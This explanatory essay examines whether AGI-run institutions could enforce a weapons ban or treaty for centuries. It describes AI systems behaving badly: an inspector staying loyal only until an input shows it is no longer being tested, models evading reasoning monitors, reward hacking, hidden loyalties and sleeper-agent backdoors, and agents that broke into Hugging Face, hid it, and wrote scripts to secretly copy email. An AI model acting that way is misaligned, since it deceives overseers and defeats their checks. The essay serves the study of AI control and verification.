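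In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that space might give defenders a more durable advantage than castles and trenches, which worked only until someone found a way past them. If star systems remained much easier to defend than attack at technological maturity, whoever first held them could keep them indefinitely. He thinks settlement could start soon after AI began to speed up research. He estimates that launching small spacecraft at close to the speed of light towards every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

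MacAskill presents this as a way early events could have permanent effects, and leaves open whether it would be good. It would remove most of the gain from a safe first strike, because no attacker could conquer a well-defended system. It would not prevent easy nukes or ruinous warming inside a settlement, but it would confine the damage to that settlement. Most strangelet-type accidents would also stay local, but if an experiment set off vacuum decay, the destruction would spread through space at nearly the speed of light.

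Defence-dominance would also make a ban impossible to enforce. If nobody can invade a star system, nobody can close its laboratories or free the people its rulers mistreat. Other settlements would have no way to stop it from developing a weapon that could overcome their defences. Humanity would be relying on such a weapon being impossible to build, which nobody can yet check.

### Is invention really like drawing from an urn?

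In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating invention as blind luck. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies before anyone develops them, much as a car mechanic knows how the parts of an engine fit together. They could then identify the catastrophic technologies and leave them undeveloped. This would prevent the danger, whereas surveillance starts only once the danger exists.

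The disagreement affects what we can infer from humanity's record so far. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions without drawing a black ball. If every draw is random and we know nothing else about the urn, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 50% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 is black. If researchers can foresee and avoid dangers, the chance could be much lower.

Bostrom partly anticipates the objection. He suggests giving the balls different textures, so that people can guess a ball's colour before drawing it. He also warns that risk assessment helps only if it leads somebody to act, and that it can spread dangerous information. Knowing how to identify black balls would help anyone who wanted to draw one. Keeping a ball in the urn would also require every competent laboratory in the world to leave it there, which brings back the problem of compliance.

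### Risks of the cure

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots and that a world authority would be a single point of failure. If it adopted a bad ideology, there might be no other country left as an example of something better. Caplan estimates that world government would make lasting tyranny considerably more likely. Since permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, someone might reasonably risk losing 15% of humanity to avoid that tyranny.

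Ćirković adds that the proposed solution could produce more people who want to destroy the world. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He therefore recommends fighting totalitarianism to shrink the apocalyptic residual. His main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. By Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual, doubling it would raise the risk only modestly, unless some of the additional people worked inside the surveillance system.

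Bostrom replies that the warning before an attack might be only hours or days, too short to build a surveillance system from nothing. He suggests building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He concedes that this creates a danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks that a system designed carefully in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. Limiting what each official can see might reduce the danger further. He does not say in his paper whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

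### Deudney's republican alternative

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that security has always required protection from two dangers, anarchy and overwhelming central power. As weapons improve, people can do one another more harm over longer distances, and living without a common government becomes more dangerous. Nuclear weapons have extended this danger to the whole planet. But a world state with enough force to subdue every country could itself threaten everyone.

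Deudney proposes a republican union, in which the members restrain one another and the centre. He calls this order negarchy, to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy. His main model is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The founders feared both wars among the states and a national despot, so they divided power between branches of government and left much of the country's armed force in state militias. Under the same principle, countries would bind themselves through arms control so deep that no single government or central body could use nuclear weapons on its own. The Acheson–Lilienthal report similarly proposed spreading nuclear plants among rival countries.

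Such a union would work well against the danger of a safe first strike, because no member could attack suddenly and no new ruler would gain the ability to do so. It could also enforce limits on emissions. But the American union lasted only 74 years before eleven states tried to leave, and it took a war that killed more than 600,000 people to restore it. The war also left the central government much stronger.

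Easy nukes would be the hardest case for a republican union. Republican institutions protect people by making officials get consent before they act, and a plot may leave very little time for that. The union could let any member's police stop a suspected attack at once and require the other members to review the decision afterwards. This would depend on the reviews staying honest even after many decades of almost entirely false alarms.

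## How could automated institutions enforce a treaty for centuries or longer?

Deudney's union would need people to keep reviewing emergency raids carefully through many decades of false alarms. Human reviewers get bored, retire, take bribes and occasionally join coups. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers an institution in which AGI systems do all the essential work, from inspecting laboratories to commanding troops. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue any of a wide range of goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that people could build one once AGI exists, and say little about whether anyone will.

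Suppose the major powers agree to ban every self-spreading agent that could kill a large part of humanity, and set up an agency of AGI systems to enforce the ban worldwide. For this to last, the agency must preserve the ban's meaning, keep trying to enforce it, and survive accidents and enemies.

### Storing the meaning of the ban

A written ban would soon run into cases that its drafters had not considered. It might be unclear whether the ban covered a vaccine designed to spread from person to person, a microscopic machine that copies itself, or a computer file containing the genome of a lethal virus. A written text preserves too little of its drafters' thinking to settle such questions. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technology.

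They suggest storing the rule in a mind that can judge new cases. If scientists learn to run a copy of a human brain on a computer (whole-brain emulation), the founders could leave copies of themselves. Otherwise, they could train an AGI judge. It would spend a long time discussing borderline cases with the founders and learning what the ban was for, and it would keep extensive records about them so that it could predict what they would have said about new cases. For each difficult case, the agency would start the judge from its stored file and ask it.

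A weapons ban is easier to store than most goals because the judge need not agree with its creators about every borderline case, such as some vaccines, as long as it stops all flagrant violations and rarely interferes with ordinary life. Some other goals could not be stored this way at all, such as a moral outlook under which it would be wrong for anyone to lock it in.

### Keeping the data intact

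The stored judge is a very large file, and hardware sometimes corrupts files. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Let p be the chance that any one copy is wrong, and suppose that errors in different copies are independent. A majority of three copies is wrong when two or three of them are, which has the probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies makes an error nearly thirty times less likely, so the agency becomes much more reliable with little extra hardware.

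Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage in any year, and every year the agency repairs damaged copies from the majority. If we count the judge as lost when most copies suffer damage in the same year, its prospects are as follows:

| Copies | Chance of loss per year | Time until loss is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 years |
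| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million years |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 57 million years |

Without the yearly repairs, damage would build up, and after about seventy years most of the copies would probably be corrupt, however many the agency had made.

Error-correcting codes can protect a file with far less storage than whole copies. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem shows that, for long enough messages, a good code can make errors arbitrarily rare while adding only a fixed proportion of extra data. If 1% of the stored bits flip at random, the theoretical minimum is about 9% extra storage, compared with 200% for keeping three copies.

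The agency must also run the judge without mistakes, and in a long computation one early error can corrupt everything after it. Finnveden and colleagues describe a standard solution of dividing the computation into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. If there are w operations, the error rate of each must fall to roughly 1/w to keep the overall risk constant. Because errors fall exponentially with the number of machines, that number needs to grow only in proportion to log(w). The total work therefore grows as w log(w), a result they take from John von Neumann (1952) and Nicholas Pippenger (1990).

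The term log(w) grows very slowly. Suppose each machine gets an operation wrong 1% of the time and the voting itself never fails. To keep the overall chance of error below 1%, a computation of a billion operations needs fifteen machines per operation, and one a billion times longer needs twenty-seven.

All these methods work on digital data, which nearly all AI systems use today. They also require errors to be independent. This is a reasonable assumption for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys all its data at once, so the agency would have to spread its copies around the world. Extra copies would not correct a mistake that the founders had built into the judge, since every copy would share it.

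### Aligning the enforcers

The founders also need systems that aim to enforce the ban. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could eventually be more dependable than human officials. People always have other desires, such as for status or survival, while developers who understood how training produces goals might build an AI system that cared about little except its task. They could also test it in thousands of simulated emergencies designed to bring out bad behaviour, and perhaps read its thoughts directly. Developers can't yet do any of this well enough. If they never can but go on building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, which would leave no human institution to enforce the ban.

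A known weakness of tests is that a disloyal inspector might behave perfectly until it meets a situation that its testers could not have staged. For example, it could wait until someone shows it the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Because the testers cannot work out these factors, the inspector would know that it was no longer in a test once it had checked them by multiplying, which takes an instant.

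One precaution would be to closely supervise an inspector whenever it received an input that nobody could have produced during testing. Another would be to examine its internal workings, which might reveal that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested. Supervisors could also alter its beliefs so that it was certain it was not being tested, then watch what it did. They could question thousands of copies separately, some under great stress and some after years of simulated experience. Finnveden and colleagues accept that future systems may be hard to interpret, but they think an institution willing to sacrifice a lot for transparency could more likely than not develop transparent AGI.

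### Keeping goals from drifting

An inspector that starts out loyal may not stay loyal. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. AI systems need not share most of these weaknesses, but the agency's inspectors would have to keep learning about new laboratory methods and new ways of hiding them. If an AGI's goals are mixed up with its habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, learning more biology might occasionally change those goals. Error correction would not prevent this, because learning changes a system even when every computation is correct.

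The meaning of the rule's terms could also change. Suppose the ban protects "people", and centuries later most people live as software that no germ can infect. An inspector might decide that the banned germs were no longer weapons of mass destruction, and it would be hard to tell whether this was value drift or a sensible response to the facts.

To limit drift, Finnveden and colleagues would give less power to systems that have learned a great deal and more to those that have hardly changed. If an AI inspector with twenty years' experience ruled that a new agent fell outside the ban, the agency could check the ruling by restarting the original judge, which has had no opportunity to drift, and telling it only what it needs to know about the case.

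The way the agency describes the case might still influence the answer. To test this, the agency could start many copies of the judge and give each the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies would then compare conclusions, and could also advise on how to brief further copies. If their verdicts depended on the order of the briefing, they would recognise that something had gone wrong. The agency could also give a fresh copy a short, accurate summary of the experienced inspector's reasoning. If the copy was confident that the inspector had abandoned a rule that was never meant to be broken, the agency would have good evidence of drift.

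A full hearing for every decision would be slow, so routine inspectors would try to do whatever the full process would recommend, and the agency would often reset them to a state it had already tested. Some jobs, such as following a network of smugglers, need years of experience. For these jobs, fresher systems would supervise the experienced one and keep testing its loyalty. They might not understand all its decisions, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic. Several nearly identical systems could also do the same job and vote, which would remove random drift just as extra copies remove random errors.

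The agency would also have to decide who interprets the ban. It could give every inspector a complete understanding of the founders' aims, or leave interpretation to a central group of judges and check only that inspectors intend to follow them. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer central interpretation for complicated goals. An inspector that intends to obey the judges will ask them when it is unsure, whereas inspectors relying on their own understanding might come to interpret the ban differently across regions and end up in conflict. A central group could fail as a whole, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several groups settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling.

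Doing this to human minds would be seriously wrong, and it might also be wrong to do it to AI systems if they can suffer. Finnveden and colleagues leave that question open. They think the methods are worth studying anyway, because unscrupulous people might use them.

### Blocking ideas to prevent drift

Some inputs might defeat all these checks. A particular argument might divide the judges no matter how the agency briefed them, or lead the fresh systems to judge every experienced one disloyal. Finnveden and colleagues think the agency could usually find the cause and redesign its systems. If it could not, a sufficiently cautious agency could refuse to consider the argument. It would settle the case safely but imperfectly, for instance by forbidding a borderline vaccine, and use simple AI filters to keep the argument away from its other systems.

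A more fearful agency could avoid all philosophy that its work did not strictly require and, if it had enough power, stop everyone else from doing philosophy too. Values that would not survive examination could then last indefinitely because nobody would examine them. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their claim may hold only for institutions willing to do this, because if moral inquiry leads every careful thinker to similar conclusions, an institution that kept inquiring could not preserve different values. They hope few institutions would refuse to inquire. Many people would regard a permanent halt to moral thought as a disaster in itself.

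New technology raises a similar problem because it creates cases that the founders never considered, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt that inventions alone would cause much drift. An agency determined never to face such a case could stop all technological and social change, which would leave its inspectors with little new to learn.

A narrow ban should need much less of this than a religion or a complete moral code would. A judge can decide whether a virus would kill a billion people without knowing what makes a life go well, and people could transform their ethics and politics without changing the judge's answer. It would be harder to avoid stopping research, because the agency would have to keep some biology off limits to everyone, and the same experiments often lead to both weapons and cures.

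### Surviving disasters

An earthquake could destroy one of the agency's data centres, but only a worldwide natural disaster could destroy them all. Most such disasters would harm computers less than people. Supervolcanoes and large asteroids do much of their global damage by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops for several years. Machines with nuclear power or large energy stores could keep running through the darkness, and germs could not infect them. Computer viruses might appear by accident, but digital error correction can almost eliminate the kind of copying errors through which biological viruses evolve.

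A big enough object from space could melt the Earth's surface, but the largest to strike in the last 100 million years, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, did most of its worldwide harm through the atmosphere. On this basis, Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to last at least millions of years. To outlast the Earth, it would have to move to other star systems. It could stay within a few light years so that its parts could communicate, or spread across the galaxy and give every expedition the same stored goals and a fixed procedure for settling differences if two later met.

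These arguments concern the institution's survival. A volcanic winter that did not disrupt the agency's computers could still starve most of the people the ban was meant to protect, so the founders would have to secure food supplies separately.

### Resisting everyone else

Finnveden and colleagues next assume a dominant institution, meaning one with uncontested military and economic superiority. They also assume it can make as many reliably aligned AGI systems as it wants. In our example, the governments that created the agency would have to give it this military and economic superiority.

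If AGI systems ran its power stations, factories and police, an enforcement agency would not need to fear strikes or mutinies. Opponents would have to attack it instead, and it could have enough loyal systems to assign one to watch each person on Earth. A plot against the entire agency would probably take many suspicious steps, and the agency could learn from each step it missed. Unaligned AI systems would be harder to watch than people, because a less capable watcher might not understand what they were doing. The agency might therefore have to keep its own systems as capable as any others, perhaps by banning better ones.

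An automated institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone constantly. Finnveden and colleagues think it would have to stop others from acquiring very destructive weapons or comparable military strength, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It could probably tolerate free speech, since its essential staff would be AI systems that no speech would turn against it. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage where power is concentrated. They also point out that any civilisation that wants to avoid destruction must control very destructive weapons, so much of the surveillance would be necessary even if nobody wanted to lock anything in.

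Even if founders let people amend the ban by voting, the goals they give the agency might later conflict. For example, an agency told to stay in power, obey the public and not influence people's opinions would have to give up one of these goals if new technology led the public to want it abolished.

### What watching everyone would cost

*AGI and Lock-in* bases its economic case for surveillance on prices from 2022. Renting eight Nvidia A100 chips then cost about $10 an hour, and together the chips probably performed at least as many operations per second as a human brain. At that price, monitoring one person day and night with a human-level AI system would have cost about $88,000 a year. Monitoring eight billion people would have cost about seven times the world's annual output, and there were only enough chips to run a few million such systems.

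Prices have since fallen slightly. In 2025 specialist cloud companies rented out the H100, the A100's successor, for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. Three H100s do about as much work as eight A100s, so one watcher cost about $6 to $9 an hour. Watching everyone would still have cost about four to six times the world's output, and the chips would have used around five times as much electricity as the world generates.

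Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about prices after AGI, when they expect computing to be much cheaper and the world much richer. They note that the cost of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Bringing the bill below 1% of present world output would require a further fall by a factor of about 400 to 600, which would take a little over ten years at the fastest of those rates and about thirty-five at the slowest. If AGI also made the world economy ten times larger, a factor of 40 to 60 would be enough. Their conclusion seems reasonable on those assumptions, but rental prices have recently fallen at close to the slowest rate in the range.

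Less thorough surveillance is already affordable. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) reports that China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, many of which now use AI and facial recognition. One man, Lao Duan, had lost his job and fallen behind on his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's system recognised him at a major intersection and displayed his face, name and identity number on a billboard, with a message calling him untrustworthy.

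If an AI model examined one image from each of those cameras every ten seconds, at a hundredth of a US cent per image, the cost would be about $190 billion a year, or $135 for each person in China. This is close to Bostrom's estimate of $140 per person for his scheme. Street cameras that can identify a debtor cannot show what someone is growing in a basement, so enforcing our ban would require sensors in laboratories, checks on who buys the equipment, and AI systems able to interpret the data.

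### Binding future governments

Many governments would gain from a ban on such weapons if they could trust one another to keep it. That trust is hard to establish because a government cannot bind its successors. A new leader can withdraw from a treaty, or secretly break it, as long as scientists and soldiers follow orders. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can prevent an agreement that both sides want, because each knows that the other may later change its mind.

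Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI could enforce a treaty for centuries or longer. Governments with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between those values, then give the systems enough military power to uphold it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes two ways this might work.

In the first scenario, a single country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. This AGI might govern directly, or all military and police AI might obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. These forces would also stop anyone from building AI forces that aren't loyal to the constitution. The dominant power would store copies of the original AGI in several places and periodically reload one to check that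 the working systems have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

In the second version, which needs no dominant power, two rival countries build a treaty into all their military and police AI. MacAskill thinks each country could verify that the other had done so only if people understood an AGI's internal workings far better than they do now. He thinks some such treaties would appeal to both sides because they would prevent the waste of war and economic conflict, though the countries might not want them to last for ever.

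Either arrangement would deprive later leaders of the means to break promises. Suppose that, under our ban, a new president orders the army to produce a forbidden virus. The army's AI systems refuse, and the police systems close any laboratory that tries. Announcing that the country had left the treaty would make no difference unless the treaty allowed it to leave. If each of two powers had a 1% chance per year of abandoning an ordinary treaty, the chance that both were still keeping it would fall to one half after 34 years. Cutting each power's annual chance to 1 in 100,000 would extend that period to about 35,000 years.

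The changeover would still be dangerous because the country that finished first would have forces that refused to break the treaty, while its rival's forces would follow any order until they too were converted. The Baruch Plan ran into the same difficulty over which side should give something up first. Two countries could reduce the danger by converting a few units at a time and inspecting each other's units at every stage. A treaty between two powers would also leave every other country free to make the virus unless the two agreed to enforce the ban on outsiders.

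*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a more modest proposal, in which AI agents follow their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. The agents use the treaty's text to determine what they must refuse to do. Some companies already train AI models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that include the laws of war.

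An agent that refuses to break a treaty does not necessarily enforce it. A treaty-following agent would not help its own government make the virus, but it would have no duty to look for terrorists who were making one, and the proposal covers only agents that states use. The proposal also does not by itself stop a later government from replacing these agents with others that lack such limits. In MacAskill's version, the existing forces are meant to prevent this by stopping anyone from building disloyal ones.

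Limits built into the agents could make verification less intrusive, however. Inspectors often need to see so much that a government fears for its military secrets, which is one reason arms control talks fail. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, countries might accept less human inspection if they could confirm that the other side's agents were unable to break the agreement. The same assurance could make some promises easier to believe. For example, if a leading country offered to share the benefits of advanced AI with weaker ones, they would now have little reason to trust the offer, because the leader could break its promise once it was further ahead.

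Loyal AI agents with no legal limits could make treaties less reliable than they are today. Such an agent would have no conscience and no career or freedom to lose, and it would be unlikely to tell a journalist what it had done. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people became more dishonest when they delegated tasks to machines, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme because Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected. If AI systems had run the institute, there might have been no one who could defect. As armies and laboratories automate, governments may therefore need something like treaty-following agents just to keep the protection that human consciences provide.

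### How confident are the authors?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption solid, and are somewhat less certain about aligning AGI and keeping it aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they do not claim to have ruled out every source of drift.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. Lasting for billions or trillions would require space travel, and so considerably more technology. The civilisation would also have to survive physical events that nobody can yet predict, since the universe is less than 14 billion years old and scientists have studied it for only a few centuries. Leaving aside interference by aliens, who might already be stronger than the institution when they first met it, they think a trillion-year stable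 society is more likely than not to be possible. They also give a more cautious estimate, a probability of at least 20% that such a society is feasible. That figure does not measure how likely people are to create one.

All of this assumes AGI, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that developers might need more time after it arrives to make it reliable enough for stable institutions. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution, and they think getting that agreement would be much harder than paying for the institution. But they think AI that fell short of human ability in some areas might be enough, and that values might even stabilise without great effort.

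They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth because a civilisation could last that long while stagnating completely. If it gave up growth and new technology, they think it could quite easily keep its values from changing. A society that wanted to keep its weapons ban and also go on inventing things would be relying on the methods against drift, and they are less sure about that part of the argument.

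## What could make automated enforcement fail?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an agency that guards against random errors by keeping many copies of its judge and following the majority. This would not correct a mistake in training the judge, because every copy would share it.

### Faults that every copy shares

Suppose each copy of the judge makes random errors in 1% of cases, and a flaw in its training leads every copy to the same wrong answer in another 0.1%. A single copy is then wrong about 1.1% of the time, a majority vote of three about 0.13%, and a majority vote of five about 0.101%. Adding more copies can't reduce the error below 0.1%. At that rate, an agency that heard one difficult case a year would have an even chance of a wrong ruling within about 690 years, and one that heard a hundred a year would have the same chance within about seven. Attackers could increase the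 risk, since a group that learned which kind of pathogen the judge overlooked would make that kind on purpose.

Separate teams could build different judges, but those judges might still miss the same pathogens. If two judges each missed 0.1% of pathogens and their errors were independent, both would miss the same pathogen only once in a million cases. But in 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment that casts doubt on such independence. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but they failed together far more often than chance would explain, partly because different programmers had trouble with the same parts of the problem.

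AI judges' mistakes might overlap even more, since developers use similar methods and much of the same training data. If the second judge missed a tenth of the cases the first one missed, the pair would miss one case in 10,000, ten times fewer than a single judge but a hundred times more than two independent judges. The agency would also have to decide what to do when the judges disagreed. If either could close a laboratory on its own, the pair would miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

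Finnveden and colleagues point out that large hardware failures are usually easy to notice. A flaw in the judge's training might go unnoticed until a forbidden agent escaped. The agency would therefore have to keep searching for such flaws, perhaps by paying outsiders to find them, and keep the results away from anyone who might exploit them.

### Do AI systems stay within their limits?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

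Astra was also harder to monitor. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra's was less likely to reveal misconduct. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. The results still weaken the case for trusting Astra, because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when testers can see less of the reasoning behind it.

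Models also differ greatly in how often they engage in reward hacking, which means raising their score without doing the task. The security company Gray Swan measures this, and according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An AI inspector would be reward hacking if it kept the number of reported violations low instead of finding illegal laboratories. The figures come from only 25 test scenarios, so they do not show how often a model would cheat in ordinary inspection work.

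Some failures have happened outside such tests. In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be a contained evaluation, and tried to hide what they had done. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that this behaviour came from safety training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

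Reliable enforcers may still be possible. Finnveden and colleagues never claimed that present systems would be good enough, and *AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons why founders would face an easier alignment problem than AI developers in general. First, AI of roughly human ability would be enough. Second, a dominant institution could keep unaligned systems out of use, so the enforcers would not have to compete with them and the institution's engineers could spend years studying how each system worked. Third, the enforcers' values would only have to be close to the founders' own.

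The last reason is a good one for a narrow weapons ban, as long as the small differences don't include a willingness to let a lethal pathogen through. The other two depend on the institution already being dominant. Inspectors with human-level ability would be adequate only if nobody else had better AI. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools, can already find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Developers also have little time for slow and thorough methods until someone stops the competition.

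So the founders would face the easier problem only after taking the hardest political step. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if AGI spreads before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. The founders would need to use human inspectors and ordinary diplomacy to restrain AI development before they had the AI enforcers.

### Who decides what the ban covers?

Even a loyal enforcer has to apply the ban to inventions its drafters did not foresee. This can be hard even when the drafters try to prepare, as they did with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. They added a statement that if defences based on "other physical principles" appeared, the two countries would discuss limits on them. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted defences such as space-based lasers, announced that the treaty allowed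 it to develop and test them. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected this reading, but Paul Nitze, who had served on his team, came to accept it. The Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

The dispute is a problem for the proposal to store the founders' understanding and consult it later, because the negotiators were alive and asking them did not settle the question. MacAskill's comparison with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton has a similar problem. In 1791 the two men disagreed about whether the American Constitution let Congress charter a national bank. Madison thought it did not, yet as president he signed a law creating one in 1816. An agency with copies of both men would have needed a way to settle their disagreement. If it had copied only Madison, the answer would have depended on the year the copy was made.

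Finnveden and colleagues reply that when a case is unclear, a central judge can make a ruling that everyone accepts, without disturbing the rest of the institution's values. That seems right for a borderline vaccine, but it is less reassuring when the judge must decide how far the agency's power extends. Suppose the founders ban self-spreading agents, and two centuries later somebody invents a weapon that kills on the same scale without spreading. A narrow reading of the ban would leave the weapon legal, while a broad reading would give the agency authority over a new field of science without any government's agreement.

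Careful drafting can reduce the number of cases that a rule fails to anticipate. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. But inspectors enforcing a rule based on purpose have to judge what a laboratory is for, and the Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme inside a supposedly civilian organisation. A numerical limit is easier to check, but a change in technology can make it meaningless.

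### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if someone has secretly trained it to serve them instead of its official purpose. An engineer working for one of the founding governments might train the AI inspectors to overlook that government's laboratories, or to obey a coded order years later. The inspectors would otherwise do their work well, so nobody could detect the loyalty from their record. Since the agency would command overwhelming force, whoever its AI systems secretly served could rule the world.

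Researchers have built small versions of this problem to study it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a chosen cue appeared, then act harmfully. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed.

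The result is weak evidence because it comes from only four teams and one planted aim, but it suggests that a government would do little to reassure its rivals by letting their inspectors only talk to its enforcement systems. Full access would reassure them far more, though it might also expose military secrets.

A long-lived agency's AI systems would presumably help to build their replacements, so a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation of enforcers to the next. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions. A compiler could insert a secret weakness into other programs and into every later version of itself, with no trace in the code that programmers read. If nobody found the hidden loyalty in the first generation of enforcers, later inspectors who used the agency's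 own tools might never find it.

The best protection against hidden loyalties is probably for rivals to build the system together. Each would have strong reasons to look for anything the other had hidden in it, and each could rebuild parts of the system with its own tools and compare the results. This makes a jointly built enforcer safer than one built by a single dominant power. Joint building gives less protection to countries outside the project, because the builders could agree to make the system secretly loyal to themselves.

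### False alarms

Any system that detects violations will sometimes raise false alarms. In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, mainly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the incident came to causing a war.

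The Soviet Union was then developing Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the military command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made accidental war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could afford to wait when a warning was unclear.

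Perimeter required several conditions to be met at once, and an enforcement agency could do the same. Suppose it has three independent sensors, each of which gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and misses 1% of real violations.

| The agency acts when | Average time between false alarms | Real violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports a violation | 11 months | 0.0001% |
| Two of the three do | About 900 years | 0.03% |
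| All three do | 2.7 million years | 3% |

Requiring two of the three sensors to agree seems a good compromise only if the sensors' errors are independent. If something like sunlight on clouds falsely triggers all three on one day in 100,000, the agency will have a false alarm about every 210 years if it requires two sensors, and about every 270 years even if it requires all three.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Petrov's superiors might have had to decide within minutes whether to start a nuclear war. An agency that suspected a laboratory could cut the power, seal the building, send someone to look, and compensate the owners if it was wrong. Growing a pathogen generally takes days, which leaves some time to check. Such false alarms would be a nuisance and sometimes an injustice, but they wouldn't threaten the world's survival.

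False alarms would be far more dangerous if the suspect were another state's army, since a mistaken raid could look like the start of a war. Requiring human approval might help, but not if people came to approve out of habit. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules say which decisions belong to people. Petrov was useful because he had his own reasons to doubt the computer, and an officer who had seen ten thousand correct alarms would have fewer reasons to doubt it.

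### How rivals could check each other's systems

MacAskill's treaty between two rivals would require each side to confirm that the other's military and police AI obeyed the agreement. Nobody has worked out how to do this in full. Most verification research deals with the easier task of confirming that nobody is secretly building AI above an agreed limit.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. Coalition members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and would have to approve and monitor those that use more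 than 10^22. Several models available in 2025 had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, including DeepSeek-R1 with about four times as many.

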